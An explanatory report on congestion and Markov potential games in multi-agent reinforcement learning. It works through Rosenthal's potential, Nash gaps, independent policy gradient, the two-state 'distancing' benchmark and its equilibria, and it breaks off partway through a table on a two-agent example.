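# Congestion games in multi-agent reinforcement learning: equilibrium, coordination, and softmax versus direct policies

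## What is a congestion game, and what does it mean for agents to learn one?

A congestion game models agents who share a set of resources. Each agent's payoff depends on the resources it picks and on how many agents use each of them. The standard example is drivers choosing among roads, but the model also covers users of a communication network or jobs waiting for a processor. Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973 and proved that every one has at least one Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice.

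Game theorists mostly asked which equilibria exist and how good they are. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, share an environment and each adjusts its behaviour by trial and reward. Researchers in this field also ask whether agents that start from arbitrary behaviour and each improve their own payoff will reach an equilibrium, how soon, and which one. Congestion games suit this question because of the function on which Rosenthal based his proof.

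A congestion game has a finite set of agents and a finite set of facilities, such as roads, links or processors (many authors call them "resources"). Each agent picks one set of facilities from its list of allowed sets. Each facility e has a cost function cₑ, where cₑ(n) is the cost to each user of e when n agents use it. An agent's total cost is the sum over the facilities it picks. The restrictive part is that this cost depends on how many others chose each facility, not on which others did (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*).

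### Three drivers and two roads

Suppose three drivers each choose between two roads. When n drivers use a road, the delay is n on road A and 2n on road B. Since delay depends only on how many drivers use each road, the eight joint choices reduce to four splits.

When all three drivers are on road A, each has a cost of 3. A driver who moves alone to the empty road B lowers her cost to 2, so she moves. The two drivers left on A then also have a cost of 2 each. Nobody gains by moving again, because a second driver who switched to B would have a cost of 4, and the first would have a cost of 3 if she returned to A. Two drivers on A and one on B is therefore a Nash equilibrium. No other split is an equilibrium, but this one has three versions because any of the three drivers can be the one on B.

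Rosenthal found a single quantity that tracks all these private calculations at once. Imagine that the users of a facility arrive one by one, and write down for each arrival what the facility costs at that moment. With three drivers on A this gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Adding up over all facilities gives Rosenthal's potential:

Φ = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(nₑ)]

where nₑ is the number of agents on facility e. Nobody pays this sum (three drivers on A pay 3 each, which makes 9). It is useful because of how it changes when one agent moves. If a driver leaves facility e, the sum for e loses its last term, cₑ(nₑ), which is exactly what she was paying. If she joins facility j, the sum for j gains a new last term, cⱼ(nⱼ + 1), which is exactly what she will pay there. So the change in Φ equals the change in her own cost, whoever she is and wherever she goes. Where agents pick several facilities at once,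 the ones an agent keeps contribute nothing to either change. A function with this property is an exact potential, and a game that has one is an exact potential game.

| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Cost to each on A | Cost to each on B | Rosenthal's potential | Total cost | Most that one driver saves by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | – | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 6 | 0 |
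| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 6 | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 | 18 | 5 |

If a driver in the bottom row switches to A, her cost falls from 6 to 1, and the potential falls by the same amount, from 12 to 7. The equilibrium has the smallest potential, 5. A minimum of Φ is always an equilibrium because no single move can lower Φ there, so no driver can lower her own cost by switching.

The potential Φ also explains why selfish improvement has to end. Suppose agents move one at a time, and each switches only if that leaves it strictly better off. Every such switch lowers Φ, so no joint choice can come up twice. Since there are finitely many joint choices, the sequence must stop, and it can stop only when no agent has an improving switch left. The final joint choice is a pure Nash equilibrium, where "pure" means that every agent makes a definite choice instead of a random one. In the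 road example, the longest sequence has two moves, which take the potential from 12 to 7 to 5.

This guarantee holds only when drivers switch one at a time. If all three drivers on A notice at the same moment that B has a lower cost and switch together, each incurs a cost of 6. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that drivers reach an equilibrium quickly. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, recall that computing a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in general. This means it is as hard as any problem in a broad class of local search problems, which computer scientists take as evidence that no fast general method exists. Some special cases are easy, such as road networks in which all drivers share one origin and one destination.

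### Crowding that pays, and the reach of the definition

The potential exists whether cₑ rises, falls or does both, so crowding doesn't have to hurt in a congestion game, despite the name. For example, the numbers in the road example can be read as payoffs. Three friends choose between café A, which is worth n to each of its n visitors, and café B, which is worth 2n to each of its n visitors. The potential takes the same four values, 6, 5, 7 and 12, but each improving move now raises it.

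The equilibria change completely. With two friends in A and one in B, everybody would rather move. With all three in A, each gets 3 and would get 2 by leaving alone, so they stay. With all three in B, each gets 6 and would get 1 by leaving alone, so they stay there too. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, and friends who begin in the worse café have no individual reason to leave, even though everybody would get twice as much if they all moved. Much of the learning literature uses games of this kind. In the two-state test game described in the next section, including the version used in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026), an agent's reward grows with the number of others who choose the same action.

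Every congestion game is an exact potential game, by Rosenthal's argument. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved the converse, that every finite exact potential game is a congestion game once one relabels the actions as sets of facilities. Michou and colleagues call the two classes "isomorphic".

The converse is more surprising, because a potential game need not involve facilities. One way to see why it holds is to start by splitting each agent's payoff in an exact potential game into two parts. The first is the potential, which all agents share. The second depends only on the other agents' actions, because when an agent switches actions, its payoff and the potential change by the same amount.

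To reproduce the shared part, we create one facility for each joint action. An agent uses every facility whose joint action contains the action it takes, and a facility yields the potential of its joint action only when every agent uses it. Only the facility for the joint action being played meets this condition, so each agent receives the potential of that joint action. To reproduce agent i's remainder, we create one facility for each combination of the others' actions. Agent i always uses all of these, and another agent uses one whenever its own action differs from the action listed for it there. Each of these facilities yields a payoff only when it has a single user. Agent i is the only user exactly when the others play the listed combination, so i receives its remainder and the other agents receive nothing from these facilities.

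Garrido-Merchán works through a small game that does not involve roads. Two agents have two actions each and unequal payoffs, and the potential takes the values 0, 2, 3 and −1 over the four joint actions. The construction turns this game into a congestion game with eight facilities. The equivalence preserves choices and payoffs, but the number of facilities grows with the number of joint actions, so it loses the compact description that makes road networks convenient. Still, a result about learning in exact potential games is also a result about learning in congestion games, and vice versa.

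### States, policies and values

Rosenthal's drivers choose once, but a learning agent chooses repeatedly, and its choices may change the conditions all agents face next. For example, a road that carries too much traffic today may be under repair tomorrow. The usual model for this is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. At each step, all agents see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously, and each agent receives its own reward. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the joint action. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the ordinary setting of reinforcement learning, and a Markov game with one state is the same game played repeatedly.

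A policy πᵢ is agent i's rule of behaviour: πᵢ(a | s) is the probability with which agent i takes action a in state s. A joint policy π contains one policy per agent, and the agents make their random draws separately. The value of a joint policy to agent i, starting from state s, is its expected discounted reward:

Vᵢ(π; s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where rₜ is agent i's reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 100. Each agent has a value function of its own, and each of those functions depends on everybody's policy.

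The notion of equilibrium carries over. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Nash policy as a joint policy in which each agent's policy maximises that agent's value from every starting state, given the policies of the others. At least one always exists when states and actions are finite, a result of Arlington Fink from 1964. Learning algorithms get close to such a policy without hitting it exactly, so one needs a measure of closeness. The usual one is the Nash gap, the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone:

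Nash gap(π) = max over agents i and policies πᵢ′ of [ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ]

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all agents except i, and the values are averages over the random starting state. A joint policy with a gap of at most ε is an ε-Nash policy. The last column of the road table shows the Nash gap of each split, which is 1, 0, 2 and 5 respectively.

Single-agent learning has a simpler measure, the distance from the value of the best policy. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, explain that this measure does not extend to many agents because what is best for one depends on what the others do, and several combinations of policies may each be an equilibrium. The Nash gap measures only stability, so it is zero even for three friends in the worse café.

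Since the gap can increase during learning, theorists often bound its average over the iterations. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) call this average the Nash regret in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*. If the average is below ε, then at least one of the joint policies produced during learning is an ε-Nash policy, though not necessarily the last one.

A learner normally passes through random policies on its way to a definite choice. Suppose each of the three drivers takes road A with the same probability p. A driver then expects A to cost 1 + 2p and B to cost 6 − 4p. These are equal at p = 5/6, where no driver can do better by changing her own probabilities, so this too is a Nash equilibrium. Each driver's expected cost is about 2.67, compared with 2 in the pure equilibria. Michou and colleagues prove that when costs strictly increase with use and all agents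 have the same options, there is exactly one equilibrium in which all agents behave alike, as measured by how often each agent uses each facility. They also show that the expected potential curves downward from this equilibrium in the directions in which the agents become different from one another. In the road example, the expected potential is 5.75 at p = 5/6, against 5 when two drivers settle on A and one on B. The drivers do better by splitting up, but the game doesn't determine which of them should take B.

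### Learning alone, together

A policy gradient method improves a policy by moving its parameters in the direction that most increases the agent's value. If the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, Ding and colleagues give the gradient as

∂Vᵢ / ∂πᵢ(a | s) = d(s) · Qᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that play spends in state s, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the long-run value to agent i of taking action a there, averaged over what the others do. Valuable actions get the stronger push. States that play rarely visits get a weak push whatever the actions are worth, which slows learning there.

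In the one-shot road game, the formula reduces to the negative expected cost of each road. If all three drivers choose by tossing a fair coin, A costs 2 on average and B costs 4, so the gradient pushes all three towards A. The size of the resulting change in probabilities depends on how the agent parameterizes its policy, which a later section covers.

In independent learning, all agents make such updates simultaneously, each to its own policy and from its own information. The main attraction is that this scales to many agents. Sun and colleagues note that the complexity of independent learning grows linearly with the number of agents, while the joint action space grows exponentially. For example, if eight agents each choose one of four facilities, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 joint actions, but their separate policies need only 32 probabilities per state.

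What counts as an agent's "own information" varies. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) use a strict definition under which players cannot see one another's policies, losses or value functions, or even share a source of randomness. But an analysis can restrict what agents see of each other and still give them other information they would lack in practice. Many convergence theorems give each agent the exact gradient of its own value at every step. That gradient depends on every agent's policy, and a real agent would have to estimate it from experience.

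In independent learning, each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn. If the others keep their policies fixed, agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities account for the others' random choices. The best policy in that process is i's best response to the others' policies. Garrido-Merchán calls this reduction exact, but adds that its assumption of fixed policies fails whenever agents learn simultaneously.

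In the road game, if the other two drivers always take A, a driver finds that A costs her 3 and B costs 2, so she should learn to take B. If the others start choosing by coin toss, her average cost becomes 2 on A and 4 on B, so she should learn to take A instead. Her earlier experience was accurate, but it is out of date because the other drivers now behave differently, even though the roads are the same.

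Garrido-Merchán describes a 2003 theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell about deterministic, memoryless rules under which each agent responds only to its own payoffs and the play it observes. No such rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Rules with some memory and randomness can avoid this limit, but efficiency is a further problem. Yorulmaz and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that independent learners in general discounted Markov games cannot compute even a coarse correlated equilibrium to good accuracy in polynomial time. This is a weaker target than Nash, in which the agents' choices may be correlated and no agent gains by committing in advance to ignore the correlation. They also give an independent method that computes one in quasi-polynomial time, so the task is slow but possible. Neither result assumes any special structure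 in the game.

An exact potential is such a structure. If the agents' values have a potential Φ, then each agent's value equals Φ plus a term that the agent's own policy cannot affect, so the gradient of its value with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of Φ with respect to that policy. After a gradient update, each agent must project its policy back onto valid probabilities, and Leonardos and colleagues show that doing this separately for each agent gives the same result as doing it for all of them at once. So when every agent takes a step of the same size on its own value, the agents together take one ordinary gradient step on Φ. None of them needs to know that Φ exists. Each agent's environment still changes as the others learn, but Φ is a fixed function of the joint policy, so the theory of gradient ascent on a fixed function applies.

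In the road game, that surface is the expected value of Rosenthal's potential, with the sign reversed because the drivers are lowering costs. In a Markov game, Φ has to match differences in long-run value. A potential for the rewards in each state does not guarantee that such a Φ exists. Leonardos and colleagues construct games that have a potential in every state but none over the long run.

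## How does the two-state test game work, and what are its equilibria?

Leonardos and colleagues tested their convergence theorem on a small Markov game with two states, each of which is a congestion game. Later researchers reused the game, often with small changes, and it became a common test for agents that learn independently.

### The rules

At every step, eight agents each choose one of four facilities, A, B, C or D. In the first state, called "safe", an agent at facility k earns wₖ × nₖ, where nₖ is the number of agents there, including itself, and wₖ is a fixed positive weight. The weights increase from A to D. An agent therefore earns more when more agents share its facility, and each additional agent raises its reward most at D.

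If more than four agents choose the same facility, the game moves to the second state, called "distancing". Rewards there follow the same formula, but every agent also loses a constant c at each step, whichever facility it picks. The game returns to the safe state when no facility has more than two agents, which with eight agents and four facilities means exactly two at each.

The distancing state is easier to enter than to leave. Only one of the 165 ways to divide eight agents among four facilities leads back to the safe state. If all agents choose uniformly at random, each step in the safe state has about an 11% chance of triggering distancing, and each step in the distancing state has about a 4% chance of ending it. They would spend roughly three quarters of their time in the distancing state.

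Because of the transition rule, an action that earns an agent more now can reduce what every agent earns next. Suppose four agents are at C and four are at D in the safe state. An agent at C would immediately earn more by moving to D, which has the higher weight and would then have five users. But with five agents at D, all eight agents would then move to the distancing state.

### The original experiment

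In the experiment, each agent learned its action probabilities directly, four for each state, and all eight agents updated them simultaneously by policy gradient. Before each update, Leonardos and colleagues estimated every agent's gradient from a batch of 20 episodes of 20 steps each. The discount factor was 0.99 and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.0001.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 20 steps carry only about 18% of the total weight of endless play, so the 20-step episodes capture only a small part of the values that define a Nash policy. This probably matters little, since an agent that overcrowds a facility meets the consequences one step later. The learning rate was some 6,000 times larger than the rate of about 0.00000002 at which the theorem guarantees convergence. The agents converged anyway, although they did not do so consistently at still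 larger rates such as 0.001.

All 10 runs ended with the same division of agents. In the safe state, four agents chose C and four chose D, the most crowding the rule permits at the two best facilities. In the distancing state, two agents chose each facility, which returns the game directly to the safe state. Every agent's final policy was deterministic.

Leonardos and colleagues also ran the game with a different learning rate for each agent, drawn at random between 0.00005 and 0.0005. The basic argument doesn't cover this case, because when learning rates differ, the agents' joint update is no longer an ordinary gradient step on a shared function. The agents still reached the same division, and did so faster because some of them took larger steps.

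Three further variants changed the game itself:

- **Unequal penalties.** The amount that an agent loses in the distancing state depended on its facility. Leonardos and colleagues included this variant to test cooperative games that may lack an exact potential. The agents needed more iterations but arrived at the same Nash policy.
- **More agents and facilities.** Sixteen agents chose among five facilities, A to E, with E the most valuable. All runs converged to one division of agents, though some took longer than others.
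- **Random transitions.** The game sometimes moved from safe to distancing whatever the agents did, and sometimes stayed in distancing even after they had spread out. The probabilities were 1% and 10% in one set of runs, and 5% and 20% in another. The agents still converged to deterministic Nash policies, but with the higher probabilities they spent many iterations at an approximate equilibrium first.

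### Which joint policies are equilibria?

Leonardos and colleagues give only the order of the weights, and describe c as "considerably large". Working out which joint policies are equilibria requires specific numbers. The calculation below, which is original to this report, uses weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for A, B, C and D, keeps the discount factor at 0.99, and leaves c open.

Suppose first that the safe state is the only state, so crowding cannot change the state. Having all eight agents at A is an equilibrium, because each earns 8 and an agent that moved alone to D would earn 4. Having all eight at D is also an equilibrium, and each agent earns 32. The agents at A are in the same position as the three friends in the worse café.

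An equilibrium of the two-state game has to hold from either starting state. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) notes that congestion games with changing states generally have no exact potential function. We can still check for equilibria without one. When the other seven agents keep their policies fixed, an agent's policy is a best response if the agent can't gain by departing from it for a single step and then returning to it.

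Consider the outcome that the learning agents reached. In the safe state, an agent at C earns 12 per step and an agent at D earns 16. If an agent at C joins D for one step, it earns 20, which is 8 more than usual. At the next step the game is in the distancing state and the agents spread out, so the agent earns 2w − c instead of 12, where w is the weight of its assigned facility there. The game then returns to the safe state. The agent's net gain is

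8 − 0.99 × (12 − 2w + c)

and this is negative when c is greater than about 2w − 3.9. The temptation is strongest for an agent that has a place at D in the distancing state, because its one step there costs it least. For that agent w = 4, and the threshold is about 4.1.

The other deviations are less attractive. An agent at D that moved to C in the safe state would earn 15 instead of 16 and would also trigger the transition. In the distancing state, an agent at A could earn 12 − c at D instead of 2 − c, but as the third agent there it would keep the game in the distancing state for another step. This move doesn't increase its total reward once c exceeds about 0.1.

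When the penalty c is above 4.1, the four-and-four split is an equilibrium regardless of which agents go where. For smaller c, whether the split is an equilibrium depends on the assignment. If the four agents at C in the safe state are also the ones who go to A and B in the distancing state, a penalty just above 0.1 is enough.

The random transitions in the third variant make the split slightly easier to sustain. The threshold falls to about 3.4 with the lower probabilities and 3.2 with the higher ones, because an agent that triggers the distancing state may be stuck there for longer.

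But the game has other equilibria, and a larger penalty doesn't remove them. Suppose all eight agents choose D in the safe state and spread out, two to a facility, in the distancing state. The game then alternates between the states, and each agent earns 32 in one step and between 2 − c and 8 − c in the next. No agent can avoid the penalty alone. If one leaves D, the other seven still move the game to the distancing state, and the agent that left earns at most 3 instead of 32. An agent also has no reason to stay at a crowded facility in the distancing state, because that would delay the next 32. This joint policy is therefore an equilibrium for every c.

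The agents can also get stuck in the distancing state. If all eight choose D there as well, six of them would have to move at once to restore the safe state, and an agent that moves alone only loses the benefit of sharing a facility with the others. The same reasoning applies to any facility in either state. Since the agents can all crowd into any one of four facilities in each state, there are 16 equilibria of this kind. In the worst of them, all the agents stay at A in the distancing state forever.

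Large penalties also create new equilibria. For example, four agents at B and four at C in the safe state is a poor arrangement because it leaves D empty, but no agent gains by moving once c exceeds about 7.1. An agent that moves to D alone earns only 4, and one that moves from B to C brings the number there to five, which triggers the penalty. Four agents at A and four at B is also an equilibrium once c exceeds about 10.1, as is a four-and-four split between any two facilities once c exceeds about 20.2.

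The table compares some of these joint policies. Each threshold suffices for every assignment of agents to places, and each reward is a long-run average over agents and steps.

| Safe state | Distancing state | Equilibrium when | Average reward | Average reward if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at C, 4 at D | 2 at each | c is above about 4.1 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 at B, 4 at C | 2 at each | c is above about 7.1 | 10 | 10 |
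| 4 at A, 4 at B | 2 at each | c is above about 10.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 at D | 2 at each | always | 18.5 − c/2 | 8.5 |
| 8 at D | 8 at D | always | 32 − c | 12 |
| 8 at A | 8 at A | always | 8 − c | −12 |

Whether the reported outcome is good for the group depends on c. When c is below roughly 9, the agents would earn more on average by alternating between a crowd at D and an even spread, and more still by staying at D and taking the penalty at every step. Staying at D beats a split of four agents at C and four at D until c reaches about 18. Above that, no joint policy gives the group more than this split. Leonardos and colleagues say that it "leads to a maximum utility", which is right if their penalty was as large as their description suggests.

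One of their claims about the variant with 16 agents is harder to accept. They write in a caption that there are several deterministic Nash policies but "all of them yield the same distribution of agents". In the accompanying text they say this only of the Nash policies that the algorithm reached, which fits their results. The broader claim in the caption is false if crowding triggers the transitions in this game as it does in the smaller one. In that case, it is an equilibrium for all 16 agents to choose E in both states, whatever the weights, because an agent that left would be alone at a less valuable facility and the remaining 15 would still be enough to keep the game in the distancing state.

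The thresholds depend on the choice of weights. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and 6, which one of the later versions uses, the four-and-four split at C and D needs a c of about 10.1 instead of 4.1, and it becomes the best joint policy for the group at a c of about 28 instead of 18. The 16 crowding equilibria remain. They exist whenever D's weight is less than eight times A's, because eight agents together at A then earn more than one agent alone at D.

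In total, 176,400 deterministic joint policies produce the reported division of agents. There are 70 ways to choose which four agents go to C in the safe state, and 2,520 ways to assign the eight agents to four pairs in the distancing state. Agents prefer some of these policies to others because an agent at D earns a third more than an agent at C at every step. An agent at C would like to swap places with one at D, but it cannot do so by changing only its own policy.

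### What the learning curves measure

To show how quickly the agents learn, Leonardos and colleagues plot a quantity they call L1-accuracy. For each agent, they add up the absolute differences between its current action probabilities and its final ones, over both states and all four facilities. They then average over the agents:

L1-accuracy = (1/8) Σᵢ Σₛ Σₐ | πᵢ(a | s) − πᵢᶠⁱⁿᵃˡ(a | s) |

Despite its name, this is a distance, so lower values are better. If every agent starts with equal probabilities and ends with a deterministic policy, the curve starts at 3 and ends at 0.

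Each curve shows the distance to the policy that the agents had at the end of the same run. There is no single target to use instead, because 176,400 joint policies lead to the same outcome and different runs will usually end at different ones. As a result, every curve ends at zero, whatever the agents have learned. A curve would also fall from 3 to 0 if all eight agents converged to A, or if the experimenter stopped the run before the agents reached any equilibrium. The paper's caption calls this quantity the distance to the "Nash policy", but that is justified only if we already know that the final policy is a Nash policy.

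The original experiment provides separate evidence for that, because Leonardos and colleagues also show where the agents ended up. The calculation above confirms that four agents at C, four at D and an even spread in the distancing state is an equilibrium for any sizeable c. The curves also indicate when the agents settled there.

The L1 distances show little about how close to equilibrium the agents were along the way. If one agent at C exchanges places with one at D in the safe state, starting from the four-and-four split with c = 20, the new joint policy is at a distance of 0.5 from the old one. It is also an equilibrium, so its Nash gap is zero. If one agent instead moves from C to D without an exchange, the distance is only 0.25, but the Nash gap is much larger. With five agents at D, the game keeps falling into the distancing state, and any of those five could at least roughly triple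 its long-run value, from about 400 or less to 1,200, by going to C.

The game is small enough to compute the Nash gap itself. Some deterministic policy is always a best response, so it is enough to check each agent's 16 deterministic policies, each of which picks one facility for each state. Evaluating them requires the probabilities of the other seven agents' 16,384 possible joint choices in each state. A computer can do this for all eight agents at every iteration.

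The weakness matters most when researchers compare learning methods. A method whose agents settle quickly on a poor joint policy, or on one that isn't an equilibrium, can have a steeper curve than a method whose agents take longer to find a good one. Researchers who compare L1 curves therefore also need to check separately where each method's runs ended.

### Later versions of the game

The first reuse came within months, in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021). The paper keeps the rules and settings, names it the "distancing game", and adds runs with softmax policies and natural policy gradient. It again tests whether the agents have settled, treating a run as converged when no agent's policy changes by more than about 10⁻¹⁵ between iterations. The paper also notes that the game is limited as a benchmark because, with only two states, the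 agents converged in far fewer iterations than the theory guarantees. It therefore adds a second game, in which agents move through a small road network and the state records each agent's location. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) later adopted a version of this second game.

Sun and colleagues changed the reward slightly. They describe multiplying an agent's weight by the number of other agents at its facility, so an agent that is alone earns nothing. With weights of 1 to 4, this lowers the penalty needed to sustain the four-and-four split from about 4.1 to about 2.1 and leaves the crowding equilibria in place. They also tested softmax policies, and kept the L1 distance so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* uses their setup to study how agents learn when they can rarely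 share data. Its agents can access the stored rewards only once every 30 episodes, in runs of 500 episodes with four random seeds.

A change to the exit rule has larger effects. Ding and colleagues write that the game returns to the safe state whenever no more than half of the agents share a facility. Under that rule, an even spread in the distancing state is not an equilibrium. With weights of 1 to 4, an agent that moved from A to D would be the third agent there and earn 12 − c instead of 2 − c. The game would still return to the safe state, so the move would not reduce the agent's later rewards. Yet Ding and colleagues report that their agents learned the same Nash policy as in the original paper, whose code they built on. Most likely, their program kept the original rule and their paper describes it imprecisely. Their experiments also varied the starting state, from almost always safe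 to almost always distancing, and used three random seeds and larger learning rates for their own method.

In *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024), agents minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and the distancing state penalises them "by 100 times more". The experiment compares the original gradient method with one based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which moves each policy part of the way towards the single action that currently looks best. Each of the five runs has 150 iterations, with 10 episodes per update, and the experiment measures the L1 distance to the final strategy. The paper calls it "clear" that the optimal strategy is four agents each at C and D, followed by an even spread if the game is in the distancing state. With so large a penalty, this is plausibly optimal for the group, but that does not make it the only equilibrium.

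The version in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) lasts two steps and starts in either state with equal probability. It also limits how often the agents may crowd. They incur a cost of 1 if more than half of them choose the same facility at the first step in the distancing state, which the paper calls unsafe, and the expected cost must stay below 0.5. The agents optimise their policies one at a time.

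At the second step, all eight agents choose D in both states because no later steps remain. At the first step, they choose actions that keep them safe if they are in the safe state. In the unsafe state, they split equally between C and D, though according to the paper they would all prefer D without the cost limit. These results match the equilibria in which the agents crowd together in the distancing state. The experiment is also more informative than most about equilibrium, because it tracks how much reward each agent gains by switching to its newly optimised policy, averaged over 50 runs. When that gain reaches zero for every agent, the agents have reached a Nash policy.

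*Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) changes the original game the most. Each facility has its own condition, normal or congested, so four facilities produce 16 states instead of two. The weights are 1, 2, 4 and 6, and a facility becomes congested when more than half of the agents use it. Agents can now respond to congestion at D by going elsewhere, and in the paper's example, few enough use C that it stays normal. The learning curves again show the average distance between the agents' current policies and their final ones.

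## Does a congestion game with changing states still have a potential function?

A congestion game with changing states generally has no exact potential function. Rosenthal's argument for an exact potential covers a single round, in which an agent's choice affects only the current payoffs. When crowding can also change the state, the same choice affects what every agent faces later, and it may affect them unequally. Most convergence theorems for independent learning assume an exact potential, so they generally don't cover these games.

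Leonardos and colleagues call a Markov game a Markov potential game if there is a function Φₛ for each starting state s such that

Φₛ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φₛ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; s) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ; s)

for every agent i, any two policies πᵢ and πᵢ′ of that agent, and any policies π₋ᵢ of the others. The equation has to hold for random policies as well as deterministic ones.

Some researchers use a second definition, which is much easier to check because it concerns immediate rewards instead of long-run values. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, study games whose state has one part for each agent, such as each driver's location. They require a function φ of the state and the joint action such that whenever one agent alone changes its action, its own part of the state, or both, the change in φ equals the change in that agent's reward. The convergence theorems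 rely on the first definition, which this one implies only under restrictions discussed below.

### Why a potential in every state is not enough

If a game has an exact potential Φ, then when two agents take turns changing their policies until both are back where they started, Φ also returns to its starting value, so the changes in the movers' values must add up to zero. A nonzero sum therefore rules out an exact potential.

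Leonardos and colleagues give three examples of how potentials in single states relate to a potential for the whole game. In the first, two agents move between two states. Agent 1 earns 2 in the first state and 0 in the second, and agent 2 earns the reverse. Their actions don't affect their immediate rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game. But each agent also picks 0 or 1, and the game stays in its current state if the picks match and switches if they differ. In the first state, agent 1 therefore wants to match and agent 2 wants to differ, as in matching pennies. Either agent can exploit a deterministic choice by the other, so the game has no deterministic Nash policy.

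Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has a deterministic Nash policy, so a game without one has no potential. Their proof starts from a joint policy that maximises the potential Φ. No agent can gain by changing only its own policy, so this joint policy is a Nash policy. If an agent randomises, it also has a deterministic best response to the others' policies. Switching to that response leaves the agent's value unchanged, because its old policy was already optimal, and so Φ stays at its maximum. Repeating this step for each agent removes all the randomness. However, a game can have deterministic Nash policies without having a potential.

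The agents in the second example have no such conflict over states. They play a version of Battle of the Sexes, in which both want to choose the same action but disagree about which one. Agents 1 and 2 earn 5 and 2 if both choose action 0, and 1 and 4 if both choose action 1. If only agent 1 chooses 0, they earn −1 and −2, and if only agent 2 does, they earn −5 and −4. The round repeats as long as both choose 0. After any other outcome, the agents earn nothing more.

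Suppose both agents start at action 0. Agent 1 switches to action 1, then agent 2 does, then agent 1 switches back, and then agent 2 does. In a single round, these moves change the movers' rewards by −10, 8, −2 and 4, which add up to zero, as they must in a potential game. In the repeated game, however, the outcome in which both choose 0 is worth 5/(1 − γ) to agent 1 and 2/(1 − γ) to agent 2. The four changes then add up to −3γ/(1 − γ), or −297 when γ = 0.99, so this game has no exact potential either.

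This game has no potential function because each agent's policy affects how long the round keeps repeating. Within one round, each agent's reward is the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the other agent's action. Over the whole game, both parts are multiplied by 1/(1 − γpq), where p and q are the probabilities with which the two agents choose action 0. An agent that changes its policy therefore changes how often it collects its remainder. The two agents' remainders differ, so no shared function can account for both.

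The third example is artificial, but it proves that a game with a zero-sum state can still have a long-run potential. Two agents play matching pennies, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. At the next step they have no choice to make, and each receives what the other got in the first step, divided by γ to offset the discount. Each agent's discounted total over the two steps is therefore zero, however they played. The agents then play an ordinary potential game, and after each round of it they return to matching pennies with some probability. As long as that probability doesn't depend on their actions, the whole game is a Markov potential game.

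Leonardos and colleagues also give two conditions under which potentials in every state do carry over to the whole game:

- **Actions do not affect transitions.** For example, the weather may change the delay on each road. The agents' remainders can then vary from state to state, but no agent controls how often each state occurs.
- **No agent can affect its own total remainder.** Transitions may depend on actions in any way, but an agent must not be able to change the expected discounted sum of its remainders by changing its policy. This holds when all agents always receive the same reward, because there are then no remainders.

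The first condition is a special case of the second. The second becomes concrete in a congestion game, where an agent that joins a facility raises Rosenthal's potential by exactly its own reward. The agent's remainder is therefore the negative of the potential that the other agents would have without it, which depends on which facilities they use. If an agent can trigger a change of state that sends the others to different facilities, it can usually change its total remainder too.

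### A two-agent version of the test game

This happens even in a very small version of the test game, according to a calculation original to this report. Two agents choose between facility A, with weight 1, and facility B, with weight 2. If they choose the same facility in the safe state, the game moves to the distancing state, where each agent loses c per step. If they choose different facilities in the distancing state, the game returns to the safe state.

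Suppose agent 1 always plays B and agent 2 always plays A in the distancing state, so each visit lasts one step. We can fix these choices because a potential for the whole game would also be a potential for any subset of its policies.

That leaves the choices in the safe state. If the agents separate, the game stays safe, and the value is 1/(1 − γ) for the agent at A and 2/(1 − γ) for the agent at B. If they meet at A, the game alternates between the two states, and the value is (2 + γ(2 − c))/(1 − γ²) for agent 1 and (2 + γ(1 − c))/(1 − γ²) for agent 2. If they meet at B, the first 2 in each expression becomes a 4. The table goes around the four deterministic choices, with agent 1's facility listed first.

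| Move | Agent that moves | Change in its value | With γ = 0.99 and c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) to (B, A) | 1 | 2/(1 − γ) − (2 + γ(2 − c))/(1 − γ²) | 248.74 |
| (B, A) to (B, B) | 2 | (4 + γ(1 − c))/(1 − γ²) − 1/(1 − γ) | −97.99 |
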